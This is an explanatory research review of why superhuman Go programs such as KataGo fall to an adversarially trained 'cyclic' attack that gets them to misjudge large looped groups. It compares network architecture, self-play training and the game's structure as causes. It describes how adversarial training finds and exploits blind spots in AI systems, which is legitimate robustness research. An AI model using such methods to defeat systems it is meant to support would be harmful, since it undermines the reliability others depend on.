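Wang and colleagues looked for the place in KataGo's 40-block network where its evaluation goes wrong. Each layer they examined has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. They ran the same network on two boards that differed only in whether the loop was complete. They also ran two versions of the network on the same board: the one they had attacked and a later one trained on positions from the attack.

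At layer 26, the same two or three channels stood out in both comparisons, with values that differed across the whole board. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. Two of these channels stood out in all three pairs that had a complete loop on one board. The difference was weaker in the pair where the looped group was alive and absent in the control pair, so moving a stone is not enough to produce it.

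The researchers then checked whether ordinary training could explain the difference between the two versions. They compared the attacked network with four earlier and four later ones. Only the last two had trained on loop positions, and these differed from the attacked network much more than the others did. The most recent one was very similar to it up to about layer 11, diverged gradually after that, and differed sharply from around layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues therefore caution that layer 26 may only be where the effects are strongest, not where the error starts.

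Message passing would be expected to produce a late start, since information needs many layers to travel around a large loop. But a running count of liberties should appear mainly on the stones of the loop, and these channels change everywhere on the board. They may reflect a consequence of the error, such as a different estimate of who is winning. If so, training on loops would change them whatever caused the error, because it changes the network's judgment of the position.

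Wang and colleagues recorded the channels but did not alter them. A stronger test would copy the channels' values from the board with the broken loop into the network's calculation for the complete loop. If this corrected the evaluation, it would show that the channels help produce the error, but not what they represent.

### What researchers found in Leela Zero

Haoxing Du used this copying method, known as activation patching, on Leela Zero while working at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Leela Zero suits this work because it receives only the positions of the stones and the colour to move, so the network has to compute everything else. Du studied ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, leaving it one way to continue at each step. The chase usually ends in capture at the edge, but a distant stone of the same colour in the group's path can save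 it.

Du built 50 pairs of boards that differed only by this rescuing stone. On average, Leela Zero gave the attacker's next ladder move a probability of about 40% without the stone and 3% with it. Du then copied parts of the network's calculation for the boards with the stone into its calculation for the boards without it. Copying a single channel in the first five layers reproduced 80% of the difference, measured on a logarithmic scale, while the next most important channel reproduced 16%. The difference arose almost as soon as information from the distant stone could reach the start of the ladder.

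A convolutional network can therefore carry a specific piece of information across the board and store it in a channel that researchers can find, as Wu's hypothesis requires. But Leela Zero appeared to have a separate channel for each of the four directions in which a ladder can run, and it did worse on ladders of unusual length, which suggests that it had not learned one general rule for ladders. If it also evaluates groups piecemeal, its errors on loops may come from several partial methods instead of a single faulty count.

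Du did not study loops. A separate group looked at a problem related to liberty counting, but it made little progress.

### Liberties or eyes

The miscount may not involve literal liberties. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo, unlike Leela Zero, gets liberty counts from a hand-written algorithm as part of its input. This does not rule out a literal miscount, because the inputs described in Wu's 2019 paper mark only groups with one, two or three liberties. The network still has to count the liberties of groups with four or more.

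Wu also expects networks to track roughly how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group, rather than its literal liberties. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of which is an eye, and the opponent needs a preparatory move before filling the other. The capture then takes three moves, so the group effectively has three liberties. A network could count such moves twice around a loop even if it had the correct number of literal liberties.

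For this reason, Wu has advised researchers to study eyes first. A network only needs to count eyes up to two, and a group with two eyes is safe no matter what surrounds it. If a network counted one eye twice around a loop, it should judge the group completely safe in almost any setting.

Miscounted liberties would have less consistent effects. A surrounded group without eyes will die however many liberties it has if every group around it has two eyes. Networks also learn little from training games about what an unusually high liberty count means, so different networks might respond to it differently. Wu has said that his own tests show the same misjudgment with eyes.

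KataGo's confidence of more than 99% while its loop is in danger would fit a miscount of eyes, but this is weak evidence by itself because KataGo is also usually far ahead on the rest of the board. The loop-breaking positions don't distinguish between the two kinds of miscount either, because breaking the loop would stop either count from going round it again.

### How much of the blame Wu puts on convolution

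In 2023, Wu was more than 70% confident that his account was broadly right. He said some details might be wrong, but thought "convnets + data scarcity" was the main reason for the problem. In this account, convolution makes the faulty method easy to learn, and training includes too few large loops to correct it.

As support, he pointed out that KataGo's evaluation of many loops changed dramatically within two months of the first training games that started from such positions. This also limits how much convolution can be blamed. If the same design can learn to evaluate many loops correctly, convolution may make the right method harder to learn, but it does not make the network unable to recognize loops.

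Wu wrote that he had no idea whether a transformer would have less trouble with loops, and that nobody he knew had tried one in Go. Tseng and colleagues have since beaten a transformer-based program with a cyclic attack, so the weakness does not require convolution. Convolution may still make it worse, since Ju and colleagues found that a network combining convolution with attention was less vulnerable.

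By March 2026, Wu's explanation had become more general. In a podcast interview that Go Magic adapted for publication, he said people are not entirely sure why neural networks make this mistake. He attributed it partly to a lack of training examples and partly to rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for loops. He no longer singled out convolution or mentioned double-counting.

His main example was the rule for recognising false eyes, which fails for the two-headed dragon. By itself, however, that rule would make a living loop look dead, whereas KataGo loses to the cyclic attack because it evaluates a doomed loop as safe. Counting eyes or liberties twice would produce that error.

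## The case that self-play training is to blame

A program built on a transformer also loses to the cyclic attack, so Tseng and colleagues looked for something else that the vulnerable programs share. They call self-play training "a likely remaining candidate". In self-play, a program's only opponent is a copy of itself, which is exactly as strong and chooses moves in the same way. Tseng and colleagues suggest that this discourages exploration and leaves the program in a local equilibrium, a way of playing that no small change improves. Such a program could judge groups by a method that works for everything its copies build but fails for large loops.

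The team reached this view by elimination. None of their experiments replaced self-play, since the transformer program also learned only from games against itself. They accept that the fault may lie in deep learning more generally. *Beyond the Board*, their summary of the work, also mentions the strategic structure of Go as a possibility.

Self-play could cause the weakness in two ways. The first is poor coverage, where games between copies contain few large, vulnerable loops, so the network learns little about them. The second is a shared blind spot, where both copies rate such a loop as safe, neither tries to capture it, and the result of the game reinforces the error. More loops in the training games would fix poor coverage, but would remove a blind spot only if one of the copies attacked them.

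### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

Training reduces the network's average loss over the positions in its training games. If d(s) is the share of training positions that are position s, and ℓ<sub>θ</sub>(s) is the network's loss there, the average is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_s d(s)\,\ell_\theta(s)$$

A position that never occurs in self-play has no direct influence on the network, and a rare one has very little. Wu estimated in early 2023 that fewer than 0.1% of games naturally produce a large loop that is not already safe for some other reason. He based this on professional Go, where a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the news.

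Suppose that such loops occur in 0.1% of training games and stay on the board for a fifth of each of those games. Loop positions then make up 0.02% of the training data. AlphaZero's squared error on a position is at most 4, which occurs when the network predicts +1 and the result is −1. Getting every loop position completely wrong would therefore add only 0.0008 to the network's average loss. An improvement of 0.001 on every ordinary position would reduce the average loss by more than fixing all of those errors. The actual gain from fixing them would be smaller still, since many loops survive and a network that predicts they are all safe is often right.

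The number of examples may not be small. If 0.1% of games contained such a loop, AlphaZero's 21 million games of Go would include 21,000 of them. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recommends a very high number of games to improve coverage, but adding more games of the same kind doesn't change the loops' share of the loss.

Wu's figure is a rough upper limit, not a count of loops in KataGo's self-play games. Adding loops to a few tenths of a percent of training games had a quick effect, which he took as a sign that loops had been much rarer than that before.

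AlphaZero's way of exploring does little to fill such gaps. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) explains that every training game starts from the initial position, and that the program draws its moves at random from the search distribution only near the start. After that, it plays the move with the most visits. It adds noise to every search throughout the game, but most of the variety comes from the opening.

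Trudeau and Bowling built a version of AlphaZero called Go-Exploit, which starts many of its games from an archive of positions from earlier games or searches. It learned faster than AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9 by 9 Go, and it won their head-to-head games. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes other ways to change the starting positions. Go-Exploit still learns by playing itself, so AlphaZero's poor coverage late in the game results from where its games start and how it explores, neither of which self-play dictates. But Trudeau and Bowling measured playing strength, not resistance to a trained adversary. KataGo was also already varying its starting positions, using its own method, before anyone discovered the cyclic attack, and it was still vulnerable.

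In small games, researchers can check whether a self-play program is less accurate in positions that its own games don't produce. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared AlphaZero's moves in Connect Four with those of a perfect solver. In games against itself, the program chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time. In positions reached by random moves, it did so in only 33 of 56 cases, or 58.9%. Poor coverage in training would produce this gap, but the sample is small and the random positions may simply have been harder. The solver also prefers faster wins, so some of the moves counted as errors may only have delayed a win.

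Coverage can also get worse as a program improves. KataGo trains on a sliding window of recent data. Under the default formula that Tseng and colleagues give, once self-play has produced a billion training examples, the window holds the latest 34 million, or 3.4%. A type of position that comes up only in early, clumsy games will eventually drop out of the window.

In *Approximate exploitability*, Timbers and colleagues (2020) attacked a copy of AlphaZero at Go. Their adversary did not pass until the board was almost full. Both players then passed and the adversary won, although AlphaZero had predicted its own victory until the end. Timbers and colleagues' best guess was that AlphaZero had seen such full boards only at the very start of self-play and had since forgotten how they turn out. There is less reason to think that KataGo forgot about loops, since even the very early network that the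 cyclic adversary rarely beat had probably not detected the trap.

### When both copies make the same mistake

AlphaZero's value output learns to predict how a game will end if both sides continue to play as the program does now. Writing π for the program's current policy, its target is

$$v_\theta(s) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\,z \mid s,\ \text{both sides play } \pi\,\right]$$

This can be very different from the result of best play. Suppose Black has a loop that White could capture with correct moves, and the game depends on it. If White's copy of the program finds the capture in one game out of 1,000, Black wins the other 999. The right prediction for Black in self-play is then 0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998, although Black's position is lost against a good opponent. More such games would only make the estimate of 0.998 more precise. A shared blind spot can therefore persist with any amount of data,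 while a pure coverage problem would shrink as the share of loop positions grew.

Search can break this pattern, but both copies search with the same network. If that network evaluates the loop as safe, the search rarely visits the moves that lead to its capture. The visit counts then become the next policy target, which keeps the probability of those moves low.

Self-play usually corrects such errors backwards from the end. If a search finds a capture one move ahead, the network learns to evaluate that position correctly. This helps later searches find the capture from two moves away, then three, and so on. This process can start for loops only if some games come close to a capture.

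Wang and colleagues found that in games the cyclic adversary won, KataGo's prediction error was much higher than in self-play for most of the game. It fell close to the self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. A shared blind spot would produce this difference, but so would poor coverage in the training data, because ordinary self-play games rarely contain the loops this attack relies on.

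A network can also keep an error that its search detects. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) gives an example from chess. White is in a balanced position and can advance a pawn to d6. The network rates the resulting position at 0.004, almost even, but the objective evaluation is −0.82, close to a certain loss. The standard search looks further ahead, rejects the pawn move and plays a rook move instead. The position after the pawn move therefore stays out of the training games, and the network has no chance to learn its true value.

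Joshi's remedy is a search in which each copy plans against a weaker version of its opponent. After a few visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the search stops improving the opponent's simulated replies. As a result, the search reaches positions that the network initially misjudges. From a quick look through the games, Joshi estimated that unusual positions became 20 to 30 times more common.

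Both players are still copies, so this too would be a fix within self-play. Joshi suggests that it could make programs harder to attack, but the experiments measured only playing strength. The method may also be less useful against the cyclic attack than in the chess example, because it finds errors that a longer search corrects, and KataGo often misses the danger to a loop even after thousands of visits.

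### Habits that an outsider can predict

In positions that training rarely covers, a network applies whatever rule it learned elsewhere. Because its parameters are fixed, it applies this rule the same way every time. An opponent who finds one mistake can exploit it in game after game, as the cyclic adversary and the humans who copied it did.

When both copies share a blind spot, self-play can also reward a bad habit. If neither copy attacks loops, defending one wastes a turn, and the program scores better by playing elsewhere. This matches KataGo's losses, in which it leaves its loop undefended although a simple move would save it. The very early network made unnecessary defensive moves that happened to save its groups, and later training may have removed those moves because they lost points against a copy.

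Tseng and colleagues describe a similar change in people. Some beginners rush to capture stones that can no longer escape. This wastes moves but can stop an opponent from using those stones later. When the beginners learn that the stones are already dead, they stop capturing them and become easier to trick in this way. Practice against any opponents who never exploit the gap could therefore remove accidental protection, just as self-play does.

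The adversary's search uses KataGo's own network to simulate KataGo's replies, so it benefits directly from KataGo's regular habits. *Beyond the Board* suggests that self-play "might reinforce certain predictable patterns" of this kind. But these habits are dangerous only where they are also mistakes. Both players in Go see the whole board, so a perfect player could always give the same reply to a given position and still be unbeatable.

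### What a winning adversary proves

If players draw their colours at random, Go is a symmetric zero-sum game, and u(σ, π) = −u(π, σ) for any two policies. Putting π in both places gives

$$u(\pi,\pi) = -u(\pi,\pi), \quad\text{so}\quad u(\pi,\pi) = 0$$

Every policy breaks even against itself, however weak it is. A rock-paper-scissors program that always chooses rock draws every game against a copy of itself but loses every game to an opponent that always chooses paper. Results between identical copies don't reveal this kind of weakness.

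A policy is a best response to itself if no other policy does better against it than it does:

$$u(\sigma,\pi) \le u(\pi,\pi) = 0 \quad \text{for every } \sigma$$

*A-PSRO* (2023) proves that in symmetric zero-sum games, every Nash equilibrium policy is a best response to itself, which means no opponent can beat it on average. The cyclic adversary scored about 0.94 against KataGo, so KataGo was not a best response to itself, and its training had stopped short of equilibrium.

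This is compatible with the local equilibrium that Tseng and colleagues suspect. In a local equilibrium, the inequality holds for every policy σ that differs only slightly from π, but it may fail for one that plays very differently. The cyclic adversary plays very differently from KataGo. A copy of KataGo that adopted only a few of the adversary's strange moves would probably do worse, and training would discourage those moves.

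The proof does not explain why training stopped short. Schmid's thesis, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), analyses an idealised form of self-play in which each player repeatedly adopts a best response to the other's latest policy. If this process converges, it produces a Nash equilibrium. But it may never converge, even in a game where both players see everything.

For example, suppose one player goes left or right and the other replies. A best response to an opponent who always goes left needs the correct reply only on the left, so it may blunder on the right. The opponent then switches to the right. The new best response corrects that blunder but may introduce one on the left, and the cycle can repeat forever. Schmid points out that the process is guaranteed to reach optimal play if each best response is also correct in positions the current opponent never reaches.

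*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states more simply that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information. Schmid's example shows that such a guarantee depends on the details of the method. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) also presents self-play algorithms that provably learn an approximate equilibrium, though its guarantees are for games with far fewer positions than Go. Self-play alone therefore does not make a program exploitable. In a game like Go, the difficulty is learning correct replies in positions that the program's current opponent does not create.

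### Why random exploration misses the attack

Suppose that capturing a loop takes a plan of 30 moves, and that self-play tries the right move at each step with a probability of 1 in 20. The chance that it makes all 30 is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^{30} \approx 10^{-39}$$

The plan would then appear by chance about once in 10<sup>39</sup> games, whereas AlphaZero trained on about 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> games of Go. AlphaZero draws new noise for every move, so one unusual move does not make the next step of the plan more likely. Even when the noise leads the search to consider a move, the search soon turns to other moves if the network rates the resulting position as bad.

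The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Unusual moves needed | Probability of each | Average number of games before the plan appears |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 20 | about 10<sup>39</sup> |
| 10 | 1 in 20 | about 10<sup>13</sup> |
| 30 | 1 in 2 | about 1 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 20 | 3.2 million |

The figure of 10<sup>39</sup> is probably far too high for the real attack. Many different sequences can capture the same loop, and a strong program would play some of the moves anyway. If only five moves were unusual, AlphaZero's 21 million games would include the plan six or seven times. Even then, so few captures would have almost no effect on the average loss.

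A program can also learn a long plan gradually if it is rewarded for parts of it. Wang and colleagues' adversary could learn the attack this way because its first opponents did not search, so a crude attack could beat them. In ordinary self-play, both copies search from the start, so a crude attack would usually fail and training would discourage it. The calculation therefore shows that a program is unlikely to find a long plan by chance alone, but it does not rule out learning such a plan step by step.

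David Silver, the first author of the AlphaZero paper, has defended learning by trial and error. AlphaGo had what he called delusions, persistent evaluation errors that led to bad moves. He told Communications of the ACM that a system has fewer delusions the more its designers trust it to correct its own errors. His team began with a collection of 100 positions that had caused delusions, but that collection couldn't reveal errors nobody had found yet.

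Wang and colleagues partly agree with Silver. They expect self-play to have already removed the exploits that are easy to discover. Errors that a copy of the program can exploit within a few moves should therefore disappear, but errors that take a long, coordinated plan to exploit can remain.

### Would other training games do better?

A network trained on human professional games would also have very few vulnerable loops to learn from, so poor coverage is not specific to self-play. Wu based his estimate of less than 0.1% on such games, and at that rate a collection of 100,000 would contain fewer than 100 vulnerable loops. Any method that learns from ordinary Go has this problem unless it gives rare positions extra weight or starts games from them.

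Human games should be less affected by the shared blind spot. Strong players know that a large loop can die, so they attack and defend it when it is in danger. A network trained on their games would see few examples, but would usually learn the right judgment from them. If a network trained only on human games still misjudged loops as badly as KataGo does, the errors shared by self-play copies could not be a necessary cause of the weakness.

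A network can also learn from self-play games without playing any itself. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, by the researchers behind the attack, reports that training convolutional networks with larger windows on KataGo's old self-play games did not reduce the weakness. The old games may have passed the weakness on, but the networks were still convolutional, and the researchers called the result confounded.

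Kong and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of wrong training targets from that of missing positions. They kept AlphaZero's self-play and search but added a solver's best moves as training targets. In Connect Four, the share of best moves rose from 78.5% to 84.9% in the program's own games, and from 58.9% to 76.8% in the random positions. The ordinary self-play targets had therefore limited how well the program played, although the new targets also changed which positions it visited.

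The same test was run in Chomp, a game in which players take turns to remove a square together with everything below and to the right of it, and the player who takes the poisoned corner loses. On a 10 by 11 board, ordinary AlphaZero chose a correct move in only 47.4% of the positions that had one. With better targets from the solver, it made no mistakes in 60 games against itself but still went wrong in 6 of 35 positions that came from random play. On a 9 by 10 board, it made a few errors in its own games and none in 34 random positions, so it was not always weaker outside its own games.

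In Go, when some of KataGo's training games began with loops already on the board, it learned to evaluate many of them correctly while still playing only against itself. Two identical copies can therefore correct each other's judgment of a loop if they start close enough to the capture. This suggests that the main obstacle for those loops was that ordinary self-play games did not reach such positions, which are also rare in human games.

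Poor coverage does not explain everything, because people also learn Go from games in which large loops are rare. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can defend against their cyclic attacks almost every time by capturing the stones inside the loop before the loop is captured. Amateurs don't need thousands of examples to do this, because they can count a loop's liberties as they would any other group's. Rare positions are dangerous for a program only if what it has learned from common ones does not carry over to them.

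## The case that the structure of the game is to blame

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the cyclic adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Game theorists call such a loop non-transitive. The game-based explanation is that Go has so many loops that a program can keep improving against its current opponent without becoming any less exploitable.

### Why best responses can go round in circles

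Suppose a program always plays rock, and each round of training replaces it with a best response to its current version. It cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back forever. Every new version beats the previous one in every game, so each round of training looks like a success. But some opponent always beats the new version in every game, so its exploitability stays at 1, the maximum. If each version instead responded to the average of all earlier ones, that average would approach an even mix of the three moves, which nobody can exploit.

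A transitive game has no such loops. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, define it as a game in which every player i has a rating r<sub>i</sub>, and the payoff between two players is the difference between their ratings:

$$u(i,j) = r_i - r_j$$

The exploitability of player i is then the gap between r<sub>i</sub> and the highest possible rating. Any player who beats i has a higher rating, so replacing i with that player always narrows the gap.

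Self-play relies on the game being transitive, so that a version that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones. In a purely transitive game, a program could in principle train against any opponent, but it learns little from a much weaker one because it already wins nearly every game. Self-play solves that problem by always supplying an opponent of equal strength.

### Splitting a table of results

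Most games are neither purely transitive nor purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any table of results splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. With n players, the rating of player i is its average payoff against everyone in the table, counting 0 against itself:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} u(i,j)$$

The cyclic part is what the differences in ratings leave unexplained:

$$c(i,j) = u(i,j) - (r_i - r_j)$$

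One player's gain is another's loss, so the ratings add up to zero. Each player's row of c therefore adds up to zero. A player that does better than its rating predicts against one opponent must do worse than predicted against others.

For KataGo, an amateur and the adversary, with +1 for a certain win and −1 for a certain loss, the table looks like this:

| | Against KataGo | Against the amateur | Against the adversary | Rating |
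|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Amateur | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Adversary | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Every row adds up to zero, so all three ratings are zero and predict that every match is even. The cyclic part is the whole table, as in rock-paper-scissors. Using the adversary's actual win rate of about 97% against KataGo changes little. KataGo's rating rises to 0.02 and the adversary's falls to −0.02, which predicts that KataGo wins 52% of their games, when it actually wins about 3%.

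The split depends heavily on which players are in the table. Suppose seven more amateurs join, and all eight lose to KataGo, beat the adversary and break even with one another. KataGo's rating becomes 0.7, the adversary's becomes −0.7, and the amateurs stay at 0. The ratings now account for 58% of the table's sum of squares, up from zero, although KataGo is as exploitable as before.

The Elo system, the usual way of rating chess and Go players, has a similar problem. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proved that when differences in ratings cannot reproduce the true results, the final ratings depend on who plays whom. Suppose the stronger side wins 90% of the games in each of the three matches. If KataGo and the adversary never play each other, KataGo ends up about 760 points above the adversary. If KataGo and the amateur never play each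 other, the amateur ends up about 760 points above KataGo.

A cyclic part can exist without a loop. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60% of games. The order is consistent, but the ratings predict that A beats C in 63% of games, and the difference goes into the cyclic part. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are transitive in this weaker sense, even though rating differences don't reproduce their results. KataGo's case is more serious because no consistent ranking of the three players exists.

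Balduzzi and colleagues also note that the "game" in their analysis combines the rules with the architecture of the agents. A loop in the table is therefore a fact about three particular players. To blame Go itself, one would have to show that its rules make such loops likely among the players that training produces.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that non-transitivity depends on skill. The height of the spinning top represents skill, and its width represents the amount of non-transitivity at that level. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everyone. It is wide in the middle, where many styles counter one another, and narrows again as play approaches perfection. They argue that people enjoy games with this shape because practice brings progress and there are many styles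 to try.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains enormous loops of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, each player first places stones only on its own half of the board, and the order in which it fills 180 points encodes about 1,000 bits. The players use this code to identify each other, and then a fixed list determines which of them resigns. The list can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single loop through 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies. But these strategies are weak and nobody would choose them. The same argument applies to chess and many video games, so it doesn't show that self-play in Go runs into loops.

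To study more sensible play, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents for each of several games. Most were search programs that looked ahead by different amounts, and some tried to lose. To sort the agents into groups called Nash clusters, the researchers computed a Nash equilibrium of the full table of results, which is a mix of agents that no single agent beats on average. The agents in this mix formed the top cluster. The researchers then removed them and repeated the process until no agents were left. In rock-paper-scissors, all three choices share one cluster, while in a transitive game with distinct ratings each player has its own.

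The clusters were largest at medium strength and smaller towards the weakest and strongest levels, as the hypothesis predicts. For Go, however, the researchers used only 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 boards. Even on the 3 by 3 board, no single agent was best, which the researchers attributed to the symmetries of the game.

All of these players were artificial, so *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) looked for the same shape in more than a billion human chess games. Non-transitivity peaked at ratings between about 1300 and 1700, where most players were, and declined towards the top. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess). Neither study covers Go, and ordinary game records are unlikely to include anyone who trained only to beat one particular opponent.

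The hypothesis would explain why self-play works so well. In a simplified model, Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a program is guaranteed to improve if it trains against enough different opponents to cover the widest level it has to pass through. Tree search and a suitable network let a program start higher up, where the levels are narrower, so it may need very few opponents besides itself.

### Does the cyclic attack refute the hypothesis?

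Wang and colleagues see their result as evidence against the hypothesis for Go. If play becomes more transitive with skill, they argue, comparisons involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive, but KataGo is part of this loop. They also let the public play the adversary on the KGS Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and was ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

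One could reply that this loop is between one strong player and two weak ones, whereas the hypothesis predicts that loops are rare only among strong players. Whether that reply works depends on how one measures skill.

KataGo ranks near the top by average results and the adversary near the bottom, so the loop spans most of the height of the spinning top. This cannot happen in the simplified model, where every strategy on a higher level beats every strategy on a lower one. In that model, KataGo, the amateur and the adversary would all have to be on the same level.

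Nash clustering gives a different result. If the table contains only these three players, they all belong to the top cluster. If a perfect player who beats all three is added, that player alone forms the top cluster and the other three, including KataGo, share the one below, so the tip is narrow again.

The attack therefore shows that loops can still be a problem for a superhuman program, although people might conclude otherwise from the hypothesis. It doesn't show that loops remain common close to perfect play, because nobody has a near-perfect player for a full-sized board to test.

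Czarnecki and colleagues could not have found this loop in their own experiments, because their boards were far smaller than the 12 by 12 points the adversary needs to win and none of their agents had trained against a particular victim. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent which appears worse than the others may belong to a loop whose other members are missing from the table. The adversary, for example, would look like just a 17-kyu player in a table without KataGo.

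Czarnecki and colleagues recognised that training can produce a very weak strategy that still beats its chosen opponents. They also expected non-transitivity to cause more problems for learning programs than for people.

### Perfect and hidden information

Go is a game of perfect information, meaning that both players see the whole board, and this is the main difficulty for the game-based explanation. It guarantees an optimal policy π* that needs no randomness and satisfies

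$$u(\sigma, \pi^*) \le 0 \quad \text{for every policy } \sigma$$

when the players draw their colours at random. Nobody beats π* on average. Every member of a loop loses to some other member, so π* cannot belong to one. All loops in Go therefore consist of imperfect players. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, every fixed choice loses to another, and only a random mix is safe.

Imperfect players often appear to form loops. In *Who is a Better Player* (2025), language models played one another at five board games, and the results contained many loops in every game except chess. Some of these loops may be due to chance, because each model met the others in only three rounds. If three equally strong players meet in pairs and luck decides each match, the results form a loop a quarter of the time.

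Loops in a game of perfect information rest on mistakes that a player could correct without giving anything up. Imagine three programs and three traps, each of which has a correct reply:

| Program | Sets | Falls for |
|---|---|---|
| A | Trap 1 | Trap 3 |
| B | Trap 2 | Trap 1 |
| C | Trap 3 | Trap 2 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A using trap 3. If A learns the correct reply to that trap, it no longer loses to C and still beats B, which breaks the loop. In rock-paper-scissors, however, a player who always plays rock can avoid losing to paper only by switching to another move, which loses to a different one.

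Hidden information creates the same problem in poker. Kuhn poker is a tiny version played with only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip. Suppose the first player always bets with the king but never bluffs with the jack. An opponent who holds the queen should then fold whenever the first player bets. But if the opponent always folds the queen, the first player should always bluff with the jack. The opponent should then call every bet with the queen, which makes bluffing a mistake again.

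To escape this loop, she has to bluff at random with the jack, because the opponent could exploit any fixed rule. The right rate follows from the stakes. An opponent who calls with the queen risks one chip to win three: the two initial chips and her bet. If one in four of the bets the opponent faces is a bluff, calling loses one chip three times for each time it wins three chips, so it earns no more than folding.

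Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of the opponent's pieces, also requires mixing, because opponents would soon learn to find and capture the flag of a player who always put it in the same place.

In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their coins among several areas, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. With ten coins and three areas, (0, 6, 4) beats (6, 4, 0), and (4, 0, 6) beats (0, 6, 4) but loses to (6, 4, 0). Each split loses to one of the others, so none of the three is best, however skilled the player. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the Nash clusters in Blotto kept growing with strength instead of shrinking. Kuhn poker seemed to behave similarly.

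Self-play also performed poorly in Blotto. Balduzzi and colleagues compared four training methods, and self-play came last when they judged it by its final program alone. When they judged it by a mix drawn from all the programs it had produced, it slightly outperformed two of the other three methods. Much of its disadvantage therefore came from using a single program in a game that requires a mix.

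More computation also helps differently in Go and poker. Wang and colleagues note that a Go program with unlimited search would never make a mistake. A poker player who worked out every possible continuation would still not know the opponent's card, and would still have to bluff at random.

### Did training go round in circles?

KataGo's training history contains a loop. Its 2022 network is much stronger than a very early one that rarely lost to the final adversary, yet that adversary beats the 2022 network almost every time. Self-play therefore made KataGo stronger overall but worse against this opponent. The early network was not necessarily less exploitable, because earlier in its training the adversary used an attack that worked on that network but did not carry over well to later ones.

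Tseng and colleagues provide a more direct test. They trained a KataGo victim and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. Victims using at least 16 visits per move typically beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, and adversaries could also beat earlier victims. If the two had been cycling through the same strategies, later victims would have started losing to early adversaries again.

The victims may have kept their defences against old attacks only because their training data still included games from every round. The adversaries' data did not go back that far, yet their attacks still worked on earlier victims. Since the adversaries also kept finding new attacks, these results fit a long list of separate mistakes, like the traps in the example above, better than they fit rock-paper-scissors.

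The experiment shows that KataGo can learn to resist one cyclic attack without becoming vulnerable again to an earlier one. It does not rule out loops during ordinary self-play, where no adversary takes part.

### What Go explains and what it leaves to the learner

Perfect information guarantees that an unbeatable policy exists, but not that a particular network can represent it. Suppose a network can represent only two of the three defences in the example at a time. Each policy it can learn then loses to one trap, and A, B and C form a loop that no further training can remove. It would be safest to choose one of the three policies at random before each game. An opponent who relied on a single trap would then win a third of the games instead of all of them.

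This is the most favourable case for the game-based explanation, because no real network can store the right move for every position in a game as large as Go. But the loop now comes from the network's limits as much as from the rules of the game. A larger network, or one that learned a more general rule, could have all three defences at once.

Limited capacity also doesn't explain the cyclic attack well. Amateurs can defend against it without an exceptional memory, and KataGo's network had enough capacity for at least part of the defence, since it later learned to evaluate many loops correctly.

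The rules of Go help explain why the mistake is so damaging. A large group can be worth more than everything the adversary loses elsewhere, so a 17-kyu player who captures one can win despite playing the rest of the game poorly. The full-sized board also leaves room for large loops and for traps too long for search to find easily.

In another game, the same misjudgment might do less damage, giving an adversary less to gain from it. But KataGo could legally have played the moves that would have saved its stones. Why it judged the group safe depends on what the network learned.

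## The case that several causes combine, or that networks generalise poorly whatever their type

Convolution and self-play may both be to blame, because what a network learns depends on both its design and its training games. When Wang's team asked on LessWrong which was responsible, the writer Gwern Branwen replied, "Why not both?" Branwen argued that if a network's design makes the general rule hard to learn, the network will learn inferior substitutes, and training may replace one substitute with another without ever reaching the rule.

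### Loops in the four corners

Branwen imagines a convolutional network that cannot recognise loops in general. An adversary beats it by getting it to build a loop in the top left corner. The network then trains against this adversary and learns to avoid loops there, but it still builds them in the other three corners. When the adversary resumes training, it switches to the top right and wins again. The network learns to avoid loops in the top right but forgets to avoid them in the top left. This cycle can repeat forever. Branwen adds that the network cannot avoid loops in every corner, because nobody can win at Go that way.

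This example makes two assumptions: that the network learns a separate patch for each corner, and that each new patch replaces the last. They lead to different results:

| What the network learns from each attack | Attack in a new corner | Return to the first corner | After all four corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general rule | Fails | Fails | No attack works |
| A patch, which it keeps | Works | Fails | No attack works |
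| A patch, which it later forgets | Works | Works | Some attack always works |

In the nine rounds of alternating training that Tseng and colleagues ran, later victims usually still beat earlier adversaries, so forgetting was not the main problem. The victims seem to have learned patches against particular attacks and kept them, but four patches were far from enough to stop new loop attacks from working.

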